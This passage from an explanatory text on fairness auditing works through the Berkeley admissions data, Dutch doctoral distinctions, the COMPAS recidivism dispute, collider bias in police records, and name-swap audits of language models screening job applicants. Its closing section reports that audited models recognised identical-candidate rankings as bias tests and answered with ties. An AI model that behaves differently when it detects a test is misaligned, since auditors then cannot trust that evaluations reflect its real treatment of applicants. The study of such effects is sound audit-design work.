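The same calculation gives a very different result for men. If they had been admitted at the women's rates, 1,389 men would have got in instead of 1,198. The difference is seven percentage points, and it is this large because so many men applied to department 1. An auditor who reported only the effect for women would find almost no bias, even though one department has a gap of 20 points.

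For the other five departments, the average gap, weighted as in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, is 0.6 points in men's favour. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in women's favour to 3 points in men's favour. An equivalence test with a tolerance of five points would therefore establish that the average gap is small, which is a stronger conclusion than failing to reject the hypothesis of no gap. The test could not establish this for each department separately, because Department 2 had only 25 female applicants and the interval for its gap runs from about 21 points in women's favour to 11 points in men's favour.

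### Kruskal's objection

Everything so far assumes that department and admission have no hidden common cause. The statistician William Kruskal challenged this assumption in an exchange with Bickel, published in a 1977 book on statistics and public policy. As Bhadane and colleagues recount, Kruskal constructed an example in which a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the decision. Comparing men and women within departments can then give the wrong answer.

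An invented example shows how this can happen. 400 men and 400 women apply, and half of each group live in the state. Both departments prefer in-state applicants and subtract ten percentage points from a woman's chance of admission, wherever she lives.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department X, in-state | 144 of 180 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Department X, out-of-state | 36 of 120 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
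| **Department X, all** | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Department Y, in-state | 14 of 20 (70%) | 72 of 120 (60%) |
| Department Y, out-of-state | 16 of 80 (20%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| **Department Y, all** | 30 of 100 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| Both departments | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |

Every woman faces a penalty, but without the data on residence, this looks just like the standard account of Berkeley. Men have a large advantage overall, and it disappears within each department.

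The reason is that department is a collider on the path sex → department ← residence → decision. Department X attracts men and in-state applicants, so the women who apply there are mostly from the state (80% of them, compared with 60% of the men). In department Y the shares are 40% and 20%. Women are therefore more likely than men to come from the state within each department, though not overall. Living in the state raises an applicant's chance of admission by 50 percentage points, so the 20-point difference in residence raises women's admission rate in each department by ten points relative to men's, which exactly offsets the penalty.

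Conditional parity can also fail when the sexes are treated alike, as in College II. Department 1 at Berkeley may be a real case of this. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that the data don't measure applicants' qualifications. If the 108 women who applied to department 1 were better qualified than the 825 men, the gap of 20 percentage points need not mean that the department favoured women. But the difference in qualifications would have to be large. To explain the whole gap, a qualification that adds 50 points to the chance of admission would have to be 40 points more common among the women.

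Bhadane and colleagues note that later papers on fairness used the Berkeley data again and again without, to their knowledge, dealing with Kruskal's point.

### The instrumental-variable inequalities

Bhadane and colleagues ask what the Berkeley data can show if department and admission may have any hidden common cause. They keep the other assumptions. Admission cannot affect sex or department, and department cannot affect sex, because of the order of events. They also assume that no hidden factor affects both sex and either of the other variables, and that nothing about the applicants affected whether they were included in the data.

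If sex has no direct effect on admission, this is the structure that economists and epidemiologists know from instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that affects a treatment and has no effect on the outcome except through the treatment. Here sex would be the instrument, department the treatment and admission the outcome. Judea Pearl showed in 1995 that data from such a structure must satisfy certain inequalities, even when the treatment and the outcome share a hidden cause. For Berkeley, the following must hold for every department w:

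max_a P(W = w, R = 1 | A = a) + max_a P(W = w, R = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1.

The first term is the share of all men, or of all women, who applied to department w and got in, whichever is larger. The second is the corresponding share who applied there and did not get in.

To see why the limit holds, suppose sex has no direct effect, and let q be the share of all applicants whom department w would admit if everyone applied there. Since nothing hidden links sex to the applicants' other characteristics, q is the same for men and women. The women who applied to w and were admitted are among the women w would admit, so they make up at most a share q of all women. Likewise, the men who applied to w and were rejected make up at most 1 − q of all men. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1, and the same is true with the sexes exchanged.

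A violation would show that sex has a direct effect, given the other assumptions. For example, suppose 70% of men and 70% of women apply to one department, which admits all the women and none of the men. The two shares are then 0.7 each and sum to 1.4. At least 70% of all women would get into this department if they applied, but at most 30% of all men would, and no hidden cause can explain this difference.

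### Berkeley could not have violated them

The table gives the two terms for each department, with the sums calculated before rounding. The last column shows the highest sum the department could have reached with the same applicants, by admitting everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

| Department | Larger share admitted | Larger share refused | Sum | Highest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
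| 1 | 0.190 (men) | 0.116 (men) | 0.307 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 0.131 (men) | 0.077 (men) | 0.208 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.110 (women) | 0.213 (women) | 0.323 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.071 (women) | 0.133 (women) | 0.204 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.051 (women) | 0.163 (women) | 0.214 | 0.285 |
| 6 | 0.013 (women) | 0.173 (women) | 0.186 | 0.324 |

The largest sum is 0.32, below the limit of 1, but no set of decisions could have exceeded that limit. Even if department 3 had admitted all 593 of its female applicants and refused all 325 men, the sum would have been 0.44. Counting applicants to the whole university would reduce that sum to about 0.18, because the department would then account for a smaller share of each sex.

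A department can violate the inequality only if the share of all men who apply there and the share of all women who apply there add up to more than 1. At most one department can meet this condition, because the shares across all departments add up to 2. Its admission rates for men and women must also differ by enough. If a share s of each sex applies there, the difference must exceed 1/s − 1, which is about 11 percentage points when s = 0.9 and 43 points when s = 0.7. When s = 0.5, the difference would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

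The invented departments X and Y also pass, with a sum of 0.75 each, even though both penalise women. The inequality is therefore least useful when applicants are spread over many departments, as they were at Berkeley, rather than concentrated in one.

### Bounds on the direct effect

The same reasoning gives a range for the size of the direct effect. Suppose an intervention sent everyone to department 1. Of all the women in the file, 4.9% applied there and were admitted, and 1.0% applied there and were rejected. Nobody knows how department 1 would have treated the other 94%, so under the intervention it might have admitted as few as 4.9% of all women or as many as 99.0%. For men, the range is 19.0% to 88.4%.

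The direct effect of being a woman is the women's rate minus the men's. It is lowest when the women's rate is as low as possible and the men's as high as possible, and highest in the reverse case:

- Lowest: 4.9% − 88.4% = −84 points.
- Highest: 99.0% − 19.0% = +80 points.

The records are thus compatible with department 1 discriminating extremely against women, discriminating extremely against men, or not discriminating at all. Bhadane and colleagues take the general formula for these bounds from earlier work and show that the bounds include zero for every department exactly when the inequalities hold.

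Bhadane and colleagues prove that when sex and decision each have two values and there are finitely many departments, any distribution that satisfies the inequalities could have come from a process in which sex has no direct effect on the decision. So if the inequalities hold, no other statistic computed from these three variables can show a direct effect. As in the case without hidden causes, the interventional, counterfactual and graphical versions of fairness all lead to the same test. A test of the natural direct effect is weaker still when hidden causes are possible, again because it averages over departments.

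### The verdict of "undecidable"

To allow for chance variation in the counts, Bhadane and colleagues also ran a Bayesian test. They started from a flat prior over the probabilities of the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision, updated it with the counts, and drew a million sets of probabilities from the resulting posterior. Every set satisfied the inequalities. They report an interval of 0.9999963 to 1 for the posterior probability that the inequalities hold.

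The precision of this number reflects the number of draws, not the strength of the evidence. A million successes out of a million give that interval whatever the data, and ten million out of ten million would have given one even closer to 1. The lower limit also stayed the same when they varied the strength of the prior, up to the equivalent of 100,000 imaginary applicants in each of the 24 combinations. A prior that strong would overwhelm the 4,526 real applicants, so the result at that setting barely depends on the Berkeley data.

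Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley decisions, in the sense of no direct effect, is "undecidable" from the available data. They add that allowing for selection would not change this, because it would only enlarge the set of possible explanations, and one without a direct effect already fits the data.

The verdict is so weak because it allows for hidden causes of any strength. Someone who knew the Berkeley departments might find it implausible that a hidden factor had as much influence as residence does in the invented example. They could then set a limit on the strength of the confounding, as a sensitivity analysis does, which would narrow the bounds. Records of residence, skills or qualifications would help more, because an auditor could hold them fixed.

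Even if department and admission have hidden causes, counterfactual fairness in its original form implies demographic parity at Berkeley, because it also forbids sex from influencing admission through the choice of department. The overall gap in admission rates therefore rules out counterfactual fairness, assuming that nothing hidden affects sex and that selection played no part. Whether that matters depends on whether it is acceptable for sex to influence admission through department. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that one can still judge the outcome unfair, because socialisation may have shaped the choice of department. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women's upbringing and education steered them towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects.

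### Distinctions for Dutch PhD students

In a newer case, a gender gap remains when people are compared within fields. Bol (2023), in *Gender inequality in cum laude distinctions for PhD students*, studied all 5,239 people who received a doctorate from a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. About 5% of dissertations receive the distinction "cum laude". The student's main advisor proposes it, a committee of five to seven scholars must agree unanimously, and two external referees must confirm the decision. Students have no influence on the procedure and do not know it is under way, so differences in willingness to apply cannot explain the gap.

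The university gave the distinction to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike the overall gap at Berkeley, this gap appeared in all six academic fields and remained after Bol controlled for field. It was also about as large among students of the same advisor.

Bhadane and colleagues applied their two analyses to sex, field and distinction. If field and distinction have no hidden common cause, the dependence within fields means the process is unfair. If they may have one, the inequalities apply. As before, all of a million draws satisfied them, so the verdict is "undecidable".

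A violation was practically impossible here too, because distinctions are rare. The share of men who studied in a given field and received a distinction cannot exceed 6.57%. For the sum to exceed 1, more than 93% of all women would have had to study in that field without receiving a distinction. With the sexes swapped, more than 96% of all men would have had to do so.

However, an explanation without a direct effect is harder to believe for the Dutch students than for the Berkeley applicants. Under the assumptions of Bhadane and colleagues, all of the overall gap would then have to come from the fields that women chose. Women at Berkeley applied to the departments that were hardest to get into, but the Dutch women did not cluster in fields with few distinctions. Women were the majority in both medicine, which had the lowest rate of distinctions (3.6%), and the social sciences, which had the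 highest (9.2%). A hidden cause could still produce the gap mathematically, but it would have to make those fields bad choices for the particular women who chose them.

Bol's data on committees also bear on the question. These comparisons are between students of the same advisor:

- When the committee was all male, 9.1% of men and 3.3% of women received the distinction.
- When at least a quarter of the members were women, the gap disappeared.

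If men wrote more of the best dissertations, that alone would not obviously explain why the gap depended on who sat on the committee. But advisors help choose the members, so committees with more women may have judged different kinds of dissertation. The advisor's sex made no significant difference to the gap, which Bol finds puzzling.

Bol does not claim to have proved bias, since men may have written a disproportionate share of the very best dissertations, though existing research offers little support for this. Controlling for publications or citations would not resolve the question, because these measures may themselves be biased against women. In Bol's view, only a controlled experiment that held dissertation quality constant could identify the effect of a student's sex.

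## Observed decisions: recidivism scores and police records

Unlike the Berkeley and Dutch records, records of criminal defendants often include a later outcome to compare with the decision, because courts track new arrests and charges. An auditor can therefore test separation and sufficiency as well as conditional parity. In the best-known case, the two sides of a public dispute used different criteria and reached opposite conclusions about the same scores.

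### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk tool from Northpointe (now Equivant). Most defendants entering jail in Broward County, Florida, answered its questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

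ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. These are the counts for Black and white defendants, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk":

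| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Higher risk, with a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Low risk, with a new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |
| All, with a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |

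The first two rows concern separation, R ⊥ A | Y. ProPublica used them to conclude that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS wrongly classified Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly classified white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

Northpointe relied on the third row in its reply. The company showed that a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. This property, predictive parity, is the half of sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R) that concerns people with the higher-risk label. Other critics of ProPublica used logistic regression to test the scores for sufficiency, which they called calibration, and found that the scores satisfied it.

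### Why the two criteria conflict

Chouldechova shows that the conflict follows from arithmetic. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members with a new arrest. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest whom the score rates as higher risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom it rates as low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated as higher risk who have a new arrest.

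In a group of N people, the score correctly puts N × p × (1 − FNR) at higher risk. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people whom it wrongly puts there. The number of wrong labels is also N × (1 − p) × FPR. Setting the two expressions for wrong labels equal gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For Broward County the three factors are:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
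- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Suppose Northpointe redesigned the score so that both groups had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35%. The false positive rates would then have to be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants, because the first factor depends only on the base rate, which differs between the groups. The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal or the score never made a mistake. COMPAS makes many mistakes, and ProPublica found that it correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants about 64% of the time.

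A developer can still choose which rates to equalise. Chouldechova calculates that bringing Black defendants' FPR down to the white rate while keeping PPV at 59% would require their FNR to rise from 28% to about 70%. Many more combinations are possible if the predictive values can differ slightly, for instance by using a different cut-off for each group.

Unequal error rates can cause harm even when predictive values are equal. If a higher-risk label added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants would serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants.

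### Statistical tests on the Broward data

Chi-squared tests on the table reject separation. The statistic is 163 for people without a new arrest and 110 for people with one, and the sum of 273 is far above the threshold of 5.99. The tests also reject sufficiency, with statistics of 3.8 for the higher-risk label and 13.6 for the low-risk label, and a p-value of about 0.0002 for the sum. But the gaps between groups are only 4 and 6 percentage points for sufficiency, compared with about 20 for separation.

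The two failures are in opposite directions. Among defendants with the same label, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have a new arrest, so by the standard of sufficiency the labels were slightly lenient towards them. The cut-off may explain part of this difference. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end of the scale, so the two broad labels might fail sufficiency even if every score from 1 to 10 satisfied it.

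The data also contain an error that matters more for sufficiency than for separation. ProPublica meant to exclude people without two years of follow-up, but it kept those who already had a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that correcting this lowers the two-year rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The error rates hardly change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but the predictive values do. With the same error rates and the corrected base rate, the share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest would fall from 61% to about 52%.

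Regression lets an auditor hold more variables fixed. In ProPublica's logistic regression, which adjusted for age, sex, prior offences, the degree of the charge and new arrests, Black defendants had 1.6 times white defendants' odds of a higher-risk score. Among people with no new arrest, Chouldechova found an odds ratio of 2.6, which fell to 1.7 after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and charge.

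In both models, each additional prior offence multiplies the odds by the same factor, and Chouldechova's model treats each year of age the same way. If those factors actually vary, the coefficient for race may absorb some of the error, which is the regression problem that causes false rejections in simulations. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Chouldechova also finds large differences in false positive rates among people with few prior offences.

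### The November 2025 study

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and tested them against many fairness criteria. Joshi divided the data into 250 parts, or folds, and made predictions for each with a model trained on the other 249. For most criteria, Joshi then used a t-test to compare the 250 rates for Black people with the 250 for white people.

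All four models predicted "no reoffending" 2 to 6 percentage points more often for white people. Joshi reports that all four violated separation. Three also failed a calibration test.

The t-tests are not reliable, however. They treat the folds as independent samples, although any two of the 250 models share more than 99% of their training data. The results also vary less between folds than chance alone should produce. The paper gives the sample size as 250,000, but its tables add up to 25,750 people. That is about 103 per fold, of whom about 44 are white. With so few people, the rate of favourable predictions for white people should vary by about seven percentage points between folds. For one model, linear discriminant analysis, the reported statistics imply variation of only about 0.6 points.

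That model's 4.9-point gap has a reported t-statistic of 87. Comparing the two groups' totals directly gives a statistic of about 8, so this gap is real, but much smaller ones may not be. Joshi calls a 0.1-point difference between another model's false positive rates statistically significant, but 25,750 people are far too few to establish that.

Most of the tests are also one-sided and can detect only harm to Black people. A five-point gap in predictive value in the other direction therefore has a p-value of 1, although Joshi describes it as "reverse discrimination".

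Another test switched each person's race in the models' inputs. This changed 681 predictions by the random forest, one of the four models, but the test did not reject the null hypothesis because similar numbers changed in each direction. Opposite effects also cancelled in the averaged tests of conditional independence. A statistical test is unnecessary here, since one changed prediction from the same fitted model is enough to show that the model uses race.

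Joshi did not test criteria based on causal graphs, arguing that the existing literature on recidivism does not supply a graph.

### Dividing the racial gap into effects

In *COMPAS Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim propose a graph, the COMPAS version of their Standard Fairness Model. They compare white defendants with all others and divide each gap into three parts. The figures are in percentage points, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

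| Gap, others minus white | Total | Direct | Indirect, through offences and charge | Spurious, through age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 8.5 | 1.5 ± 1.8 | 4 ± 0.8 | 3 ± 1.4 |
| Higher-risk label | 17 | 5.5 ± 1.75 | 7.5 ± 1.2 | 3 ± 1.5 |
| Higher-risk label, given no new arrest | 15 | 6.8 ± 2 | 5 ± 1.3 | 3 ± 2 |

The direct effect of race on new arrests could be zero, but its direct effect on the label is clearly positive. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe discriminated "purely based on race".

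This conclusion is too strong, because the direct part includes every causal path that doesn't pass through the recorded variables. The public data don't include the defendants' answers to the questionnaire. If COMPAS gave higher scores to unemployed people, and unemployment was more common among minority defendants, the resulting difference in scores would count as a direct effect of race even if the software never received anyone's race.

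The contrast between the first two rows is better evidence. Unemployment might also make a new arrest more likely, in which case it would raise both direct effects. Missing variables can explain the contrast only if they influence the score more than they influence new arrests. A badly designed questionnaire could give them that greater influence on the score without using race.

The last row has another problem because it includes only people without a new arrest. Race affects whether someone is arrested again, for example through policing, and so do many unrecorded circumstances. A new arrest is therefore a collider, and conditioning on it can make race statistically associated with those circumstances.

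The division also depends on the graph and the method. Rho and colleagues considered many graphs for the COMPAS data and attributed Black defendants' higher scores to common causes. Even with a single graph, the order of the calculation can also affect the result, just as the direct effect at Berkeley depended on whether the calculation used men's or women's choices of department. Plečko and Bareinboim's general method averages the results of the two possible orders.

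They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, drawing many new samples from the data and repeating the calculation on each. If the 95% interval excludes zero, the test rejects the hypothesis of no effect. But these intervals do not account for differences between methods. For new arrests, the same paper gives an indirect effect of 5.3 ± 0.4 points, and a later analysis with their software, *COMPAS*, gives 5.7 ± 0.5. Neither interval overlaps the 4 ± 0.8 in the table.

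A legal judgement may also need more detail than the direct, indirect and spurious effects provide. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that allows the use of age, prior offences and charge degree, but not sex or juvenile offences. An analyst would then have to split the indirect effect into parts for juvenile offences, prior offences and charge degree, and the spurious effect into parts for age and sex.

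Removing the total gap between groups does not generally remove the direct, indirect and spurious effects that make it up. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that in a linear model with randomly chosen coefficients, these effects are almost never all zero for the most accurate linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They also tried three standard methods of enforcing demographic parity on the COMPAS data, and all three substantially reduced the total gap, but none removed all the separate effects.

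### When the target is a new arrest

The analysis so far treats a new arrest as a new offence. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people without a new arrest may have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one racial group more often, the recorded target depends on race even when behaviour does not.

In an invented example, half of Black people and half of white people reoffend. In both groups, a score labels 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else as higher risk, so it satisfies both separation and sufficiency for actual reoffending. Police arrest 80% of Black reoffenders and 60% of white reoffenders, regardless of their scores, and never arrest anyone who didn't reoffend.

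| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| True false positive rate | 30% | 30% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 37% | 41% |
| Higher-risk people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Higher-risk people with a new arrest | 56% | 42% |

When judged by police records, the score fails both criteria. The recorded false positive rate is too high for both groups because it counts people who reoffended but weren't caught as mistakes, and there are more of these among white people.

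If policing in Broward County worked like this, the recorded false positive rate would exceed the true rate by more for white defendants than for Black defendants, so the true gap between the groups could be larger than the one ProPublica reported. Northpointe's reply would also be weaker, because similar rearrest rates at the same label would mean that Black defendants with that label reoffended less often than white defendants. Arrests of innocent people would change these calculations, and the Broward records cannot show how common such arrests were.

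Policing can affect the score as well as the target. Police may arrest a Black person in circumstances where they would not have arrested a white person. That arrest can add to the person's prior record, and COMPAS scores rise with the number of prior offences. The recorded score and target may then agree partly because both reflect the same policing.

### When everyone in the data was arrested

*Conditional Independence Tests*, another analysis that uses Plečko and Bareinboim's software, finds that race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, with p-values below 0.001. These are unconditional independence tests, and no variable in the file can explain the associations. The Standard Fairness Model allows for them, and they could come from historical causes or from selection.

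Selection is a natural explanation for the dependence between race and sex in the file. The proportion of men differs little between racial groups at birth, but the file contains only people whom police arrested. If race and sex both influence arrest, arrest is a collider, and studying only arrested people can make race and sex dependent. It can also make race and unrecorded characteristics dependent.

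In *The role of collider bias in understanding statistics on racially biased policing*, Fenton, Neil and Frazier (2020) argue that data limited to police encounters can hide real bias. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) applies the argument to a 2019 study by Fryer, which found no evidence of bias against Black people in police use of lethal force. If police stop Black people on weaker grounds, the Black people they stop will be less threatening on average than the white people they stop. This difference can offset a real bias in the later decision to shoot.

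In an invented example, police encounter 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people, and 200 in each group behave threateningly. Officers stop all 400 of them, along with 75% of the other Black people and 25% of the other white people. After a stop, officers are ten percentage points more likely to use force if the person is Black.

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Force against threatening people they stopped | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
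| Force against other people they stopped | 120 of 600 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| **Force against everyone they stopped** | 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Force against everyone they encountered | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The officers' decisions to stop people and to use force are both biased, but if the stop records don't mention behaviour, race and force appear independent, so the officers look even-handed. Behaviour is unrelated to race among everyone they encounter. The biased stops turn it into a confounder, because threatening people make up half of the white people stopped but only a quarter of the Black people stopped.

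### The dispute over police records

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo argued in 2020 that this problem undermines many studies of police discrimination. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) summarises their position that researchers cannot identify the causal effects of interest from records containing only people whom officers chose to stop, unless they make implausible assumptions, such as that the stops themselves were free of discrimination. Knox and colleagues focused on the use of force but suggested that their criticism applied more widely.

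Gaebler and colleagues reply that a narrower question can still be answered. They consider prosecutors who decide whether to charge an arrested person after reading the police report. The prosecutor perceives the person's race after the arrest, whereas the officer perceived it before. A study of how the prosecutor's perception affects charging can therefore use data on arrested people alone, even if racial bias influenced the arrests.

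Let R(a) be the charging decision that the prosecutor would make after perceiving the person's race as a. The quantity they want to estimate is the average of R(Black) − R(white) among arrested people. Records can identify it if positivity holds for the recorded features X and if the following condition, called subset ignorability, holds for each a:

R(a) ⊥ A | X, arrested.

Here A is race as the prosecutor perceives it. The condition means that, among arrested people with the same recorded features, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if they perceived everyone as the same race. It fails if prosecutors see witness statements that the researcher does not, and those statements are more common in white people's cases.

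If subset ignorability holds and the prosecutor's perception of race never changes a decision, charging is independent of race among arrested people with the same features. So when subset ignorability holds, a test that correctly rejects this independence is evidence of discrimination by prosecutors, whatever happened at the arrest.

Both sides are right in the invented example of police stops. If the records include behaviour, comparing people who behaved alike reveals the 10-point bias in the use of force after a stop, as Gaebler and colleagues would expect. The stop records alone cannot reveal the overall 12-point gap, because it also depends on the people officers did not stop. This limit strongly supports Knox and colleagues' caution, since much of the harm may come from the stops themselves.

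For the later decision, the dispute is about whether the records contain everything that both influenced the decision and differed between the groups. This is most plausible when a prosecutor relies on a written report and the researcher has the same report. Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the approach with about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county.

The assumption is less plausible for the use of force, where an officer reacts within seconds to movements or a tone of voice that no form records. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the two stages can sometimes be separated even for a single officer, who might glimpse a driver's skin tone before the stop and read the name on the licence afterwards. That separates the two perceptions of race, but the records still lack the details of behaviour.

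Even with a complete police report, the comparison cannot detect bias in the report itself. If officers exaggerate the conduct of Black suspects, a prosecutor who treats identical reports identically will bring more charges against Black suspects than their conduct warrants. The analysis will correctly show no discrimination by the prosecutor, even though the officers' bias has affected the charges.

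*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) addresses these problems using data from New York City. It defines causal quantities that some forms of hidden confounding do not distort, stresses the value of data on people's movements, and uses sensitivity analysis for assumptions that may not hold. In the invented example, knowing how many people the officers encountered would be enough to reveal the overall gap, because the equal 30% rates of force would apply to 80% of the Black people encountered but only 40% of the white people.

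## Experiments that change the protected attribute

The conclusions from the Berkeley, Dutch and Broward County records all depended on facts nobody had recorded, such as applicants' qualifications or offences that never led to an arrest. An experiment can avoid much of this problem. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 loan applications and tosses a coin for each, adding a woman's name for heads and a man's name for tails. The toss is unrelated to everything else in the application, including details the researcher never thought about, so no common cause can link the name N to the decision R, and P(R | N = n) equals P(R | do(N = n)). If the lender approves applications with men's names more often than chance can explain, the names caused the difference.

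Randomising also makes the statistics easier. The researcher knows that half of the applications at every income have women's names, so shuffling the names gives a valid test at any sample size.

### Fictitious job applicants

Economists use this design, called a correspondence study, to look for discrimination by employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and chose at random which one of each kind would have a Black-sounding name. The names came from Massachusetts birth certificates, and a street survey in Chicago checked that people associated them with the intended race. These are the shares of résumés that led an employer to call back:

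| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker résumés | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger résumés | 10.79% | 6.70% |
| All résumés | 9.65% | 6.45% |

The overall gap of 3.2 percentage points is about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. Bertrand and Mullainathan also conclude that a better résumé helps white applicants more. The table only weakly supports this, because the difference between the two improvements is 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 1.6.

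*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports a much bigger study, which WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* calls the largest of its kind in the United States. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, which contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

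Kline and colleagues sent four pairs of applications to each job, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Four pairs are too few to establish discrimination at a single job. The names can be assigned within the pairs in 16 equally likely ways. If an employer contacted all four white applicants and none of the Black ones, two of those assignments would give a result this extreme, so the p-value would be 12.5%. Kline and colleagues therefore applied for up to 125 jobs at each company. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of wrongly identified companies to 5%, or about one of the 23.

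In their results, men and women were about equally likely to hear from an employer overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A single test on the pooled data would have missed this variation.

### Changing names in requests to language models

Software now screens some job applicants. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to nearly all of the largest American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and age. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) mention the case in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which repeats the correspondence study with language models in place of employers.

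Researchers can make a closer comparison with a model than with an employer. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so researchers have to vary the résumés and rely on averages. If a model keeps no memory between requests, they can submit the same application under both names and compare the two decisions.

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call back each applicant in 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in each pair had the same sex, age, education and work history. They differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. The table shows results for three of the models.

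| Model | Callback gap, white minus Black names | Pairs in which the decision differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | 1,396 (5.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 points | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 points | 547 (2.3%) |

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by almost the same amount as the employers in the study by Kline and colleagues. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven of them favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these differences remained significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists only of GPT-3.5-turbo.

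The last column shows how much the average gap leaves out. For Llama-3.1-8B, only the Black applicant received a callback in about 2,180 pairs, and only the white applicant did in about 1,460. The decision differed in at least 547 pairs for every model released since 2024, including the four with no significant gap. Some of these differences may be unrelated to race, because any two names can have different associations and a model may not give the same answer every time. Submitting each application under two white names would show how many differences to expect when race stays the same.

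In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found almost no effect of names in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, gave every profile 40 names, and made 40,726 requests. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points against Black names to 0.2 points in their favour.

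One model, Qwen3.5-397B, was in both studies. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by about one point, so the studies may disagree because of their prompts and profiles as well as their choice of models. Vohra and Ravikiran also pooled the results from their five models, which could hide a preference in one of them.

Equivalence tests supported the null result for the hiring rankings, excluding any penalty for Black names above 0.052 places, which was within the preset tolerance of 0.067. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of 0.067 places.

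### How the design of an audit changes its result

In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models always declared a tie when the four candidates in a ranking differed only in name. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Such ties are weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also had the models rank candidates of different quality, with each race appearing equally often at each quality level and list position. In these rankings, the models identified the test without prompting only 2% of the time.

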